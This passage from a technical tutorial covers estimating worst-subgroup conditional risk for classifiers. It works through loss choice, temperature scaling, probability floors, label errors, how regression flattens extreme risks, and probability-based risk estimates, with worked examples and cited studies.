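| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 2.00 | 1 |

The 0-1 loss doesn't depend on confidence, which is fine if users see only the predicted class. With this loss, W_α is the error rate of the worst subgroup, which is easy to explain. The Brier loss is higher for confident mistakes than for less confident ones, but it is nearly the same at confidence 0.99 as at 0.999999. The difference between those two levels matters if a system acts without human review whenever confidence is above a very high threshold.

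Cross-entropy shows this difference but can make it hard to tell how common mistakes are, since one mistake with a loss of 13.8 counts as much as six with a loss of 2.3 each. In the image example, group B's mean loss is 20 times group A's by cross-entropy, but only about 10 times by Brier or 0-1 loss. Reporting the error rate next to the cross-entropy shows whether a subgroup has many mistakes or a few extreme ones.

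A classifier can be trained with one loss and evaluated with another, but changing the training loss changes the classifier. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks with focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ so that examples the network already classifies confidently count for less. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, calibration error was 17.5% with cross-entropy, 6.5% with Brier loss and 4.5% with focal loss, while test error stayed at about 23%. On a set of film reviews, however, focal loss gave a higher calibration error than cross-entropy, 9.2% against 7.4%.

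### Temperature

A developer can also reduce overconfidence after training by dividing all raw scores by a temperature T. A temperature above 1 makes predictions less confident without changing the predicted class. Developers usually choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a separate labelled data set, a method Guo and colleagues made popular. For their 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, this method cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% and the mean loss from 1.50 to 1.04, while the error rate stayed at 27.8%.

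Raising the temperature T reduces the losses in the tail. For a confident mistake, the loss is close to the gap between the raw scores, so T = 2 roughly halves it. A wrong prediction with confidence 0.999999 becomes one with confidence 0.999, and its loss drops from 13.8 to 6.9. If the tail is exponential with rate a, the new rate is aT. Raising T also increases the loss on correct predictions. At T = 2, the confidence of a correct prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.75, and its loss rises from 0.105 to 0.288.

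One temperature for the whole data set can leave a small group badly calibrated. In the 1,000-image example, the best T is about 1.38, which lowers the overall mean loss from 0.35 to 0.33 and that of group B from 4.03 to 2.96. On its own, group B would need an infinite temperature, which makes every predicted probability 0.5 and gives a loss of 0.69, but the same T must also fit the other 96% of the images. A good overall calibration figure after scaling can therefore hide a group in which the classifier is still far too confident.

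Mattei and Loureiro show that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the fitting data, which can easily happen with a small data set, the best temperature is zero. Every prediction is then fully confident, and a later mistake would have an infinite loss. They suggest keeping T at 1 or above. A fitted temperature may also stop working when the data change. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied them to distorted ones. For EVA, scaling made calibration worse at the two highest levels of distortion.

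Researchers sometimes use temperature scaling to reduce extreme losses. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) scaled all its classifiers first, so that the confident errors it found would reflect systematic failures and not just poor calibration. This makes sense for finding weaknesses in what a classifier has learned, but an evaluator who wants to know how a deployed system behaves should record the losses at the temperature that system uses. Otherwise the measured tail describes a different, less confident classifier. If the system includes scaling, the data used to fit the temperature T should be separate from the data used to measure the losses.

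### Numerical floors

A computer may round a very small probability down to zero, which makes the loss infinite. To avoid this, many programs use clipping, which replaces any probability below some floor with the floor itself. A floor of 10^(−7) caps the loss at about 16.1, and a floor of 10^(−15) caps it at about 34.5.

Clipping hides how far the worst losses extend, and if many examples reach the floor, the tail average depends on the floor's arbitrary value. Suppose 1% of examples have a recorded probability of zero. At α = 5%, they make up a fifth of the tail of raw losses, so lowering the floor from 10^(−7) to 10^(−15) raises the tail average by about 3.7, even though the classifier is the same.

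Recorded zeros are common with language models because evaluators often see only part of the output. When a model judges its own answer, Xie and colleagues retrieve the 20 most likely tokens (words or pieces of words) and treat the probability of any other token as zero. Dhar and colleagues tested the case where the evaluator must estimate probabilities from 20 sampled answers. The smallest probability above zero is then 1/20, which gives a loss of 3. A true label that never appears in the sample gets a probability of zero, so its loss depends entirely on the floor. They found that such underestimated probabilities also distort the fitted temperature. Zeros also occur when a model states its probabilities in words, because 100% confidence in a wrong answer implies a probability of zero for the right one.

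A cap does have a mathematical benefit. In *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on the error of fitted risks, assuming that no loss exceeds some number M. Cross-entropy satisfies this assumption only when it is clipped. The bounds grow with M, however. With 10,000 examples, M = 16.1 and 95% confidence, one term in their bound for regression is already about 0.39, more than the mean loss in the image example. For 0-1 loss, where M = 1, the same term is about 0.02. Li and colleagues avoid the need for a cap by extending their own guarantees to some unbounded losses.

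The best way to avoid these problems is to save the raw scores for all classes with the true label. The loss is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores, minus the score of the true class. Standard software can compute this without rounding small probabilities to zero. The evaluator can later apply any floor, temperature or loss to the saved scores, but can't recover the original values from clipped losses. If only clipped losses are available, the evaluator should report the number of examples at the floor next to the tail average.

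### Wrong labels in the test set

Some very large losses come from wrong labels. If a photograph shows a cat but its label says "dog", a classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.999999 gets a loss of 13.8, even though it is right. The more confident it is, the larger the loss. As a classifier improves, its real mistakes become rarer while the wrong labels remain, so wrong labels can come to account for most of the extreme tail. If 1% of labels are wrong and the classifier is confidently right about those examples, they can make up the entire tail of raw losses at α = 1%.

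We cannot tell from the losses alone whether the classifier or the label was wrong. In the image example, 48 images in group A have a loss of 3. These could be real mistakes, or images that the classifier got right with its usual confidence but that have the wrong label. Changing the label on an image with a loss of 0.05 raises its loss to 3.02.

Conditional risk is less sensitive to wrong labels than the tail of raw losses is, as long as the wrong labels are spread evenly. If 1% of labels in every subgroup are wrong, each with a loss of 13.8, they add about 0.14 to every subgroup's conditional risk and barely affect which subgroup is worst. But if the wrong labels are concentrated in one region, perhaps because one careless annotator labelled it, the classifier will appear to fail there. Using 0-1 loss caps the loss from each wrong label at 1 but does not remove the problem.

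Sorting the examples by loss and checking the labels at the top by hand finds many wrong labels quickly, but correcting only those makes the classifier look better than it is. Wrong labels that match the classifier's own mistakes have low losses, so this check misses them. An evaluator can estimate how many there are by also checking a random sample of low-loss examples. Deleting the highest losses without checking them is worse, because it removes real failures along with the wrong labels.

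## Fitting conditional risk by regression, and how the fit flattens extremes

The standard way to fit the conditional risk is least squares. Li and colleagues choose the function μ̂ that makes the average of

(ℓ − μ̂(Z))²

as small as possible over the held-out examples. The square matters, because the number with the smallest mean squared distance from a set of values is their mean. For group B in the 1,000-image example that number is 4.025, as it should be. A fit that minimised absolute errors would return medians instead, and group A's median loss is 0.05, which ignores the large losses altogether. Another temptation with such skewed data is to fit the logarithm of the loss and convert back. In group B that gives 0.63. Both shortcuts underestimate the risk before any other problem arises.

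Any regression method that minimises squared error works. Li and colleagues use XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. A decision tree splits the examples into final groups, called leaves, using questions about their attributes, such as "is the year after 2010?" The fitted value for a leaf is the mean loss of the examples in it. Boosting starts from the overall mean and adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. If Z contains images or text, a neural network can replace the trees. Evaluators usually choose settings such as the number of trees by cross-validation. They fit on part of the data, measure the squared error on the rest, and keep the settings with the lowest error.

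Li and colleagues checked the method on simulated data. The labels followed one rule for 95% of the examples and the opposite rule for the 5% with the highest values of one input, which served as Z. With α = 30%, the estimated worst-subgroup loss approached the true value of 0.647 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 256,000. The test was easy because Z was a single variable and the tail was six times as large as the rare group. With many attributes and a small tail, the fitted values can fall short for several reasons, not all of which are errors.

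### Why even a perfect fit looks too flat

A plot of fitted risks against recorded losses has a shallow slope even when the fit is perfect. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive how shallow. Write m for the fitted value and e = ℓ − m for the error it leaves. After a least-squares linear fit, m and e are uncorrelated, because otherwise stretching or compressing the fitted values around their mean would reduce the squared error. Therefore

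Cov(m, ℓ) = Cov(m, m + e) = Var(m),

and the slope from regressing the fitted values on the losses is

Cov(m, ℓ) / Var(ℓ) = Var(m) / Var(ℓ) = R².

R² is the share of the variance in the losses that the fitted values explain. Unless the fit explains all of that variance, the slope is below 1, so the best linear fit underpredicts high losses and overpredicts low ones. The same algebra holds for the true conditional risk μ(Z), whatever its shape.

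In the image example, the variance of the conditional risks is 0.04 × 0.96 × (4.025 − 0.1975)², or 0.56. The variance of the losses is 1.59, so R² is about 0.35. The other 65% is variance among images in the same group, which no function of the group label can predict.

Lee and Chen also say that the average predictions at each outcome fall on a straight line with slope R². That holds for normally distributed data but not for losses like these. Every image with a loss of 3 belongs to group A and has a conditional risk of 0.1975. Images with a loss of 0.05 have a higher conditional risk, 0.28 on average, because 20 of them belong to group B.

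Regressing the losses on the fitted values instead gives a slope of Cov(m, ℓ) / Var(m), which equals 1. Among images with a fitted risk of 4.025, the mean loss is 4.025. A shallow slope of fitted values on losses is therefore not evidence of a bad fit. However, if regressing new losses on the fitted values gives a slope other than 1, that does indicate a problem.

### Shrinkage

Most regression methods deliberately hold the fitted values back. In boosting, a learning rate scales down the contribution of each tree. If every tree separates group B perfectly and the learning rate is 0.1, each round removes a tenth of the remaining distance between the fitted value and the true one. After nine rounds the fit has covered 61% of the distance from the overall mean, and after 50 rounds more than 99%. Stopping early leaves the rest uncovered. A fit that keeps 60% of group B's distance from the mean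 gives

0.35 + 0.6 × (4.025 − 0.35) = 2.56

instead of 4.025. The ranking of the groups is correct, but the plug-in estimate at α = 4% is 36% too low.

The mean loss of a few examples is a noisy estimate, and shrinking it toward the overall mean usually reduces the expected squared error. But squared error over all examples gives little weight to a small group. In the image example, shrinking the fit to 60% raises the expected squared error by only 9%, from 1.03 to 1.12. That difference is so small relative to the noise that, on a fresh validation set with 960 images from group A and 40 from group B, the shrunk fit would have a lower squared error than the perfect one about one time in eight.

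Penalties also shrink predictions toward the mean most in small groups. XGBoost's standard penalty divides the sum of the errors in a leaf by n + λ instead of n, where n is the number of examples in the leaf. This has the same effect as adding λ examples with no error. With λ = 27, a tree keeps 97% of the distance from the mean for the 960 images of group A, but only 60% for the 40 images of group B. Later trees can recover the rest if training continues long enough.

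Networks show a similar pattern when training stops early. A linear model trained by gradient descent learns a difference between two groups faster when the groups are closer in size. By the time the model has learned 99% of a difference between two equal halves of the data, it has learned only about half of an equally large difference between 4% of the data and the rest.

### Lost resolution

Even without a penalty, a fit can give one value to examples whose true risks differ. Suppose a tree has a minimum leaf size of 100 images and puts all 40 images of group B in a leaf with 60 images of group A. All 100 images then get a fitted risk of 1.73, which is the correct mean for the leaf but much too low for group B. Limiting a tree's depth or using a model that is too simple for the data has the same effect. Li and colleagues call the last problem misspecification, which means that the best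 function the method can produce differs from the true conditional risk, and more data will not remove the difference.

The mixed leaf's error depends on the tail share. At α = 4%, the leaf gives 1.73 instead of the true 4.025. At α = 10%, it gives the correct value because it holds the same mix of images as the worst 10%. Shrinkage still causes an error at α = 10%, where the fit that keeps 60% of the distance gives 1.18 instead of 1.73.

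Here too, the fit flattens the losses of small groups most. The table shows the results for different sizes of group B, with its true mean loss held at 4.025 and group A making up the rest of the 1,000 images.

| Images in group B | Distance from the mean kept by one tree, λ = 27 | Fitted risk with at least 100 images per leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 94% | 4.03 |
| 40 | 60% | 1.73 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.58 |

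The fitted values therefore have the largest errors for the small, high-loss groups that an evaluator may be looking for. A lower penalty or smaller leaves reduce both problems but make the fitted values noisier.

### Noisy attributes

Errors in the attributes flatten the fit too, an effect called attenuation. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, studies it in astronomy, where networks estimate the properties of stars from noisy spectra. If the outcome depends on one input in a straight line, noise in that input multiplies the fitted slope by

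1 / (1 + (σ_x / σ_range)²),

where σ_x is the standard deviation of the measurement error and σ_range is that of the true values. The factor is 0.99 when the error is a tenth of the range, and 0.9 when it is a third. When they are equal, it is 0.5, a case that Ting's earlier paper, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), also illustrates. The size of the sample does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data does not help.

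A more flexible model does not help either. Ting trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 simulated examples, and it flattened predictions by the same factor as a straight-line fit. Changing the penalty on the weights made no difference. Using several noisy measurements of the same quantity did help, because their errors partly cancel.

Ting reports that noise in the outcome does not flatten predictions, but in Lee and Chen's simulations with two inputs, doubling that noise cut the slope from 0.67 to 0.34. Ting measures the slope against the true outcome, before noise, while Lee and Chen measure it against the observed outcome. For an evaluator, the true outcome corresponds to the conditional risk and the observed outcome to the recorded loss. Noise in the losses makes μ̂ harder to estimate but does not by itself bias μ̂ as an estimate of conditional risk.

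When an attribute is a category, such as region or patient group, even a low rate of recording errors can greatly distort the estimated loss for a rare category. Suppose the records give the wrong group for 2% of the images, at random. Group B keeps about 39 of its own images and gains about 19 from group A, so a third of the images recorded as B are really from A. The mean loss of the images recorded as B is then 2.77 instead of 4.025. That figure is correct for the images *recorded* as B but too low for the images that really come from B, and a better regression on the same records cannot recover the difference.

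### When the estimate is too high

All the problems so far lower the estimate, but noise in the fitted values raises it. When a flexible fit has few examples per leaf, some leaves get values that are too high by chance and others get values that are too low. These errors may cancel in the overall mean, but the tail average uses only the highest fitted values, which are more likely to be too high. Errors with mean zero therefore raise the tail average, for the same reason that the tail average of raw losses is higher than W_α.

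Suppose a tree splits each group of images into random leaves of five. The fitted values in group B then range from 0.05 to 8, depending on how many of the five images have a large loss. In a large data set with the same proportions, the plug-in estimate at α = 2% is 5.52, although the true value is 4.025. Only half of group B fits in the 2% tail, and which half is included depends on chance differences in the fitted values. At α = 4% the estimate is 4.08, only slightly too high, because group B fills the tail almost exactly and its risk is so far above group A's that chance seldom changes which images are included.

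Fitting on one part of the data and computing the tail average on another does not remove this bias. In the extreme case of one image per leaf, each new image from group B is assigned the loss of another image from that group. The fitted values then have the same distribution as the raw losses, so the estimate at α = 4% is 5.5, the tail average of the raw losses.

Work on fairness has found the same bias in simpler comparisons. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examine common measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups, including the gap between the best and the worst. All of them overstate the variation, most of all when some groups are small. For the variance, the size of the error is known exactly:

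expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

In one of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%. Sampling noise alone gives the observed accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. The worst five groups would appear to have an error rate of about 32%, although every group's true rate is 20%.

Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting the average sampling variance. They also warn that the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data, adds a second layer of noise. When the groups were truly equal, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance, even with the corrected estimate. Subtracting both layers of noise raised the coverage to 99%. In a census data set, the true positive rate had seemed to differ clearly between age and racial groups, but after this double correction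 the data were consistent with no difference.

For tail averages themselves, the size of the bias comes from finance. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, study banks that simulate many market scenarios and estimate the expected loss in each one from N further trials. The scenario plays the part of Z, and the average over the N trials plays the part of the fitted risk. When the estimation errors are small, the tail average is too high by about

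f(q) v / (2α),

where q is the cutoff at which the tail begins, f(q) is the density of the true conditional risks there, and v is the variance of the estimation error there. (The 1/α is in their derivation but missing from the final formula of the 2008 working paper.) The bias is largest when many examples lie close to the cutoff. Since v is the variance of a single trial divided by N, doubling the number of trials halves the bias. In Gordy and Juneja's example with 100 positions, one trial per scenario makes the tail average 38% too high, while 16 trials make it 3% too high.

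### What decides the direction

The table compares the fits described above. The last column gives the slope from regressing new losses on the fitted values.

| Fit | α = 2% | α = 4% | α = 10% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional risk | 4.03 | 4.03 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Shrunk to 60% | 2.56 | 2.56 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Mixed leaf (40 from B, 60 from A) | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 2% wrong group records | 2.77 | 2.77 | 1.70 | 1 |
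| Random leaves of five | 5.52 | 4.08 | 2.14 | 0.73 |

The direction of the error depends on whether fitting removes more spread than it adds. Suppose a fit shrinks each true risk's distance from the mean to a fraction s of its size and adds independent noise with variance v. If the true conditional risks have variance V, the fitted values have variance s²V + v. As a rough guide, the estimated tail average is too low if this is less than V and too high if it is more, though the shape of the tail also matters. In the image example, V is 0.56, so with s = 0.6 the noise would need a variance of about 0.36 to offset the shrinkage.

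A fit is calibrated if the examples with a given fitted risk have that mean loss. Each fitted value is then an average of true conditional risks, which has the same effect as a coarser Z. A calibrated fit therefore cannot overestimate the tail loss, except through sampling error in the tail average. Any other overestimate means that the examples with the highest fitted risks have lower losses than the fit predicts.

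Cross-validation penalises fits that are too noisy, so it tends to select fits that are calibrated or somewhat shrunk. A carefully tuned fit usually gives a tail average that is too low, while a very flexible, untuned fit often gives one that is too high. Both errors can occur in one data set, with shrinkage in a rare group and noise elsewhere.

### Remedies that stretch the predictions

Several recent methods are designed to undo the flattening. Most come from fields where researchers want to recover the outcome itself, such as a person's age or a village's wealth. An evaluator instead wants the conditional mean of the loss, so some of these methods are unsuitable.

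Lee and Chen propose outcome-calibrated regression, which minimises squared error under two constraints. The fitted values must have the same mean as the outcomes, and their slope on the outcomes must be exactly 1. In the image example, where the only input is a group label, these constraints determine the fit. They multiply each group's distance from the overall mean by 1/R², or 2.8, which gives group B a fitted risk of 10.7 and group A one of −0.08. Group B's value is higher than any loss in the data, and group A's is impossible because a cross-entropy loss cannot be negative.

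Outcome-calibrated regression is unsuitable for estimating conditional risk because it treats the ordinary variation of losses within a group as if it were shrinkage. In Lee and Chen's simulations with two inputs and a high noise level, it raised the mean squared error from about 1.0 to 3.0, while predicting the overall mean for everyone would have given 1.5. Lee and Chen have a different purpose, which is to study how the outcome relates to some other variable when only predictions are available. Even for that purpose, the estimates were unstable, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 3.3 when the true coefficient was 0.5.

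Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, work with wealth maps of Africa that a network predicts from satellite images. The maps make poor places look richer than they are and rich places poorer, so they understate the effects of aid projects. Their linear correction assumes that

prediction = k × truth + m + noise.

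The correction estimates k and m on held-out data, then subtracts m from each prediction and divides the result by k. In the paper's data, R² was about 0.75 and k was 0.79, so the correction widens the spread of the predictions by about a quarter.

Dividing by k works for comparing the average wealth of two large groups of villages, because the noise averages out. It doesn't work for a tail average of individual predictions, because it also enlarges the noise. If an evaluator also uses raw losses as the "truth", group B again comes out at 10.7, whether or not the original fit was shrunk. The correction would give the right answer if the evaluator used the conditional risk itself as the truth. For the fit that keeps 60% of the distance, k would then be 0.6 and group B would return to 4.025. But that requires examples with known conditional risks, such as images with many repeated labels or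 large named groups.

Pettersson and colleagues also test an approach based on Tweedie's formula, which estimates a true value from a noisy one by using the shape of the distribution. The corrected prediction is

(ŷ + σ² × d log p(ŷ)/dŷ) / k,

where ŷ is the prediction, p is the density of the predictions and σ² is the variance of the noise. The method assumes normal noise of constant size. In their experiments they set k = 1 to isolate the effect of the middle term. They report that the slope of predicted on actual wealth across regions rose from 0.83 to 0.90, and that the average error fell from 2.67 to 2.39.

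These gains are hard to reconcile with the formula. In the right tail the density falls as ŷ rises, so the middle term is negative and moves high predictions toward the mean. With k = 1, the correction as written shrinks the predictions further. It is therefore a poor remedy for fitted risks that are too low, though it may help when they are too noisy, provided the noise is roughly normal. Noise in fitted risks usually isn't constant. For example, a leaf of five images from group B has an error variance 38 times that of a leaf of five from group A.

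Pettersson and colleagues also compare an older method that instead adds a penalty during training for systematic errors within any fifth of the outcome range. It raised the slope to 0.99 and lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70. For losses, it has the same flaw as outcome-calibrated regression, because it groups examples by observed outcome. The fifth with the highest losses includes many examples whose losses were high only by chance, and the penalty raises their fitted risks.

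### Correcting for noisy attributes

Ting's method, LatentNN, deals with attenuation at its source. It treats the true inputs as unknown and estimates them together with the network's weights, by minimising

Σ (y − f(x_latent))² / σ_y² + Σ (x_obs − x_latent)² / σ_x².

The first sum rewards accurate predictions, and the second keeps each estimated input x_latent close to its measured value x_obs. In simulations with one input, the slope of predictions on true outcomes returned to about 1 even when the measurement error was as large as the range. With three related inputs and the same measurement error, the slope reached only about 0.7, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary network.

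Of these methods, LatentNN estimates the quantity closest to what an evaluator needs, the mean outcome as a function of the true attributes. However, the user must know the size of the errors in both the inputs and the outcome, and the method assumes that these errors are normal. For losses, the "error" in the outcome is the variation within a group, which is far from normal and much larger in group B than in group A. The formula also does not apply to categorical attributes such as region.

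Even with the correct function f, the tail average is still distorted, because the evaluator must apply f to noisy attributes, which are more spread out than the true ones. If f is linear and the true attributes and their measurement errors are normal with equal variance, the standard deviation of the predictions is 41% too high, so the tail average lies 41% too far above the mean. With the attenuated fit, it would lie 29% too close to the mean. The corrected function is useful for learning how risk depends on an attribute, but applying it directly to noisy records overestimates the tail average instead of underestimating it.

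### Recalibrating against new losses

A simpler repair for shrinkage is to regress new held-out losses on the fitted values and use the resulting line as the new fit. This puts the noisy losses on the outcome side, where noise adds uncertainty but no systematic flattening. For the fit shrunk to 60%, the slope is 1.67, and

0.35 + 1.67 × (2.56 − 0.35) = 4.03,

which restores group B's risk up to rounding. For the random leaves of five, the slope of 0.73 pulls the fitted values back toward the mean. Unlike the methods that match the outcome, this one aims at the conditional mean.

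A single line cannot correct shrinkage that differs between groups, and its slope depends heavily on a few large losses. Evaluators can instead correct the tail average by comparing held-out losses with fitted risks for the examples in the estimated tail. Alternatively, they can avoid the regression by computing expected losses from predicted probabilities.

Recalibration also does not restore lost resolution. The mixed leaf already has a slope of 1, because its 100 images have a mean loss of 1.73, just as the fit predicts. Separating group B requires a finer fit, which means either collecting more examples from the rare group or accepting noisier values.

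## Estimating risk from predicted probabilities instead

A regression on losses may have only a few dozen noisy values from a rare group, and it tends to shrink them toward the overall mean. An alternative starts from label probabilities instead. Once a classifier has given its probabilities for an input, the evaluator can calculate the loss it would incur under each possible label. Only the chance of each label is unknown. If ℓ_k is the loss when the true label is k, then

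conditional risk at input x = Σ P(k | x) ℓ_k,

where P(k | x) is the true probability of label k for that input and the sum runs over all labels.

Suppose a classifier predicts with probability 0.95 that an image shows farmland. Its loss is 0.05 if the label is "farmland" and 3 if it is not. If 80% of images like this one show farmland, the conditional risk is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.64.

This is the risk for a single input, so Z here is the whole input. An evaluator who wants W_α for a coarser Z, such as region, should average the estimates within each region before computing the tail average. Otherwise the tail average can be too high.

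### The classifier's own probabilities

The easiest substitute for P(k | x) is the classifier's own predicted probability for label k. With cross-entropy loss, the sum then equals the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a standard measure of how spread out they are. The result is therefore called the self-entropy estimate, and computing it requires no labels or second model.

It fails on confident mistakes, which make up most of the tail. Suppose a two-class classifier predicts with confidence 0.999 but is right only 90% of the time. Its loss is 0.001 when it is right and 6.9 when it is wrong, so

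self-entropy estimate = 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 6.9 = 0.008

true conditional risk = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.69.

The estimate is too low by a factor of almost 90. If the confidence rises to 0.999999 and the accuracy stays the same, the true risk doubles to 1.38, while the estimate drops to about 0.00001.

In the 1,000-image example, the classifier's confidence in group A is always about 0.95, and the self-entropy estimate is 0.20, which is nearly correct. In group B, its confidence is 0.95 on the images it classifies correctly and 0.9997 on those it gets wrong. The estimate for group B averages 0.10, so the group looks half as risky as group A, although its conditional risk is 20 times as high. At α = 4%, the tail would consist of group A images, with a tail average of 0.20 instead of 4.025.

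With K classes, the self-entropy estimate also cannot exceed ln K, which is 0.69 for two classes, 2.3 for ten and 6.9 for a thousand. A two-class classifier therefore cannot produce an estimate close to group B's true risk.

Better calibration does not fully solve the problem. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond calibration* that even a perfectly calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can give probabilities far from the true ones, because inputs with the same confidence can have different chances of being classified correctly. They call the resulting error the grouping loss, and found it in modern image and language networks, notably when the data had shifted. Suppose a two-class classifier has confidence 0.9 on every input. It is right on 95% of one group, which makes up four fifths of the data, and on 70% of the rest. It is calibrated, since it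 is right 90% of the time overall. Its self-entropy estimate is 0.33 for every input, which matches the mean loss, but the smaller group's conditional risk is 0.76.

### Probabilities from a second model

A second model, trained to predict the labels, can supply P(k | x) instead. The classifier's output still determines each ℓ_k, so the second model doesn't have to learn where the classifier makes mistakes. If the second model assigns probability 0.9 to the true label of every image in group B, the estimated risk is 7.2 for images the classifier gets wrong and 0.35 for those it gets right. The average is 3.77, close to the true value of 4.025.

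For two classes, the error of such an estimate is simple to work out:

error in risk = error in probability × difference between the two possible losses.

With cross-entropy, that difference is the gap d between the classifier's raw scores. At confidence 0.95, d is about 2.9, so an error of 0.1 in the second model's probability changes the estimated risk by 0.3. For group B's confident mistakes, d is about 8, so the same error changes the estimated risk by 0.8. The second model therefore has to be most accurate where the classifier is most confident.

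The model used to estimate losses does not have to be more accurate overall than the classifier. *Active Testing* (2021) presents a way to estimate a model's mean loss when labels are expensive. The method labels inputs with high estimated losses more often, then reweights the results to remove the resulting bias, so better loss estimates make the result more precise. In one experiment, with a ResNet trained on only 250 images of clothing, choosing inputs by the ResNet's self-entropy gave a worse estimate than choosing them at random. A random forest, a much simpler model, gave the best results of the options tried. *Active Testing* attributes this to the forest making different mistakes from the ResNet. A classifier is a poor choice for estimating its own losses because it can never disagree with its own predictions. This pattern did not hold for a Bayesian network designed to have well-calibrated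 uncertainty, where self-entropy beat random choice and the random forest did no better than self-entropy.

Training a second model can take a lot of compute when the classifier is a large language model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) proposes reducing this compute by putting a small random set of labelled examples in a language model's prompt and leaving that model unchanged afterwards. The resulting probabilities are relatively crude, which is a bigger problem for estimating the risk directly than for choosing inputs to label.

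Any error in the second model passes straight into a direct estimate. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, warn that replacing true labels with a second model's predictions generally biases the estimated mean loss. It can still work well when few labels are available and the second model is very accurate, but the bias matters more as the number of labels grows. They propose averaging

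ℓ − λ(ℓ̃ − R̃)

over the labelled examples, where ℓ̃ is the loss computed with the second model's label, R̃ is the mean of ℓ̃ over all test inputs, and λ is a number that sets the strength of the adjustment. The term in brackets averages zero over the full test set, so with λ fixed in advance and suitable sampling weights, a bad second model adds noise but no bias. If the two kinds of loss vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 makes the estimate more precise when the correlation between the unadjusted estimate and the adjustment is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 does so when it is above 0.25. This protects the overall mean. It does not make the estimate for any particular input correct.

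### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Vasilyev and colleagues compared the two approaches, which they call "regression-based" (fit the losses) and "calibration-based" (estimate the label probabilities and take the expected loss). Their theoretical results favour the calibration-based approach. They assume weak realizability, which means that the probability model's family of functions includes the true label probabilities. The best model in that family then gives the exact conditional risk. For losses below M, the average error in the estimated risk is at most M times the average error in the probabilities, summed over the classes.

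Another bound limits the error of a fitted second model based on the size of its training set. Like the bound for regression, it grows with M. With ten classes, 10,000 examples, M = 16.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 5.6, which is too loose to use with cross-entropy.

Their formal argument against regression covers 0-1 loss with perfectly predictable labels. In that setting, a second model can reach zero error with enough data. For some classifiers a loss regression cannot, because it would have to reproduce the classifier's decision boundary. The proof uses an extremely irregular boundary. An evaluator can avoid most of this difficulty by giving the regression the classifier's prediction as an input.

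The experiment used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and estimated their cross-entropy loss on each test image. One was a small convolutional network (CNN) with a mean loss of 1.30, and another was an 8-layer ResNet with a mean loss of 0.57. The strongest second model was an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet.

| Source of the estimate | CNN, absolute error | CNN, squared error | ResNet, absolute error | ResNet, squared error |
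|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the classifier's own design | 0.96 | 4.06 | 0.47 | 1.92 |
| Probabilities from EfficientNet | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 1.40 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 1.71 | 5.13 | 1.98 | 5.46 |
| Loss regression, classifier's own design | 2.36 | 10.86 | 0.63 | 1.88 |
| Loss regression on the classifier's internal features | 1.09 | 4.07 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
| Loss regression, EfficientNet | 2.77 | 15.10 | 0.39 | 1.89 |

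EfficientNet's unscaled probabilities gave the lowest error in every column, by a large margin for the weak classifier and a modest one for the stronger classifier. Probabilities from a second model of the classifier's own design did less well, and for the ResNet all three loss regressions had slightly lower squared error than these probabilities. So the benefit came mainly from having a better second model.

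Some of the regressions were also weak baselines. Assigning every image the classifier's mean loss would give an average absolute error of at most twice that mean, or 2.6 for the CNN. The EfficientNet regression had an error of 2.77, which is worse than this constant estimate.

Temperature scaling raised the errors sharply. Vasilyev and colleagues suggest that it calibrates probabilities for groups of inputs but distorts them for individual ones. Such distortions can change the estimated risk substantially. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest equally, so that its loss under any other label is 9.1. Lowering the second model's probability for the predicted class from 0.99 to 0.9 then raises the estimated risk from 0.09 to 0.91. But an absolute error of 1.98 for a classifier with a mean loss of 0.57 suggests that the temperature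 was badly chosen, so the result is weak evidence against temperature scaling in general.

The table does not show how well each method estimates tail losses. The true conditional risk of a CIFAR-10 image is unknown, so each error is the absolute difference between the estimate and the observed loss, averaged over the test images. Absolute error also favours estimates that are too low, because it is minimised by the median loss rather than the mean. In the 1,000-image example, the true conditional risks have an average absolute error of 0.43, while an estimate of 0.05 for every image has an error of only 0.30. For group B, any estimate between 0.05 and 8 gives the same absolute error.

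A second experiment tested more directly whether the estimates identify risky images. Passing an image to a human incurred a fixed penalty, and the system did so whenever the image's estimated risk exceeded that penalty. For the ResNet classifier, risk estimates based on EfficientNet's probabilities had a higher absolute error than those based on the ResNet's own (0.62 against 0.48), but they led to a lower average total loss at a penalty of 0.5 (0.26 against 0.38). At a penalty of 2, where only the riskiest images should go to the human, they led to a higher average total loss (0.61 against 0.57). A low average error therefore did not guarantee good decisions, and the best source of probabilities depended on how far into the tail the threshold lay.

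### When losses are predictable

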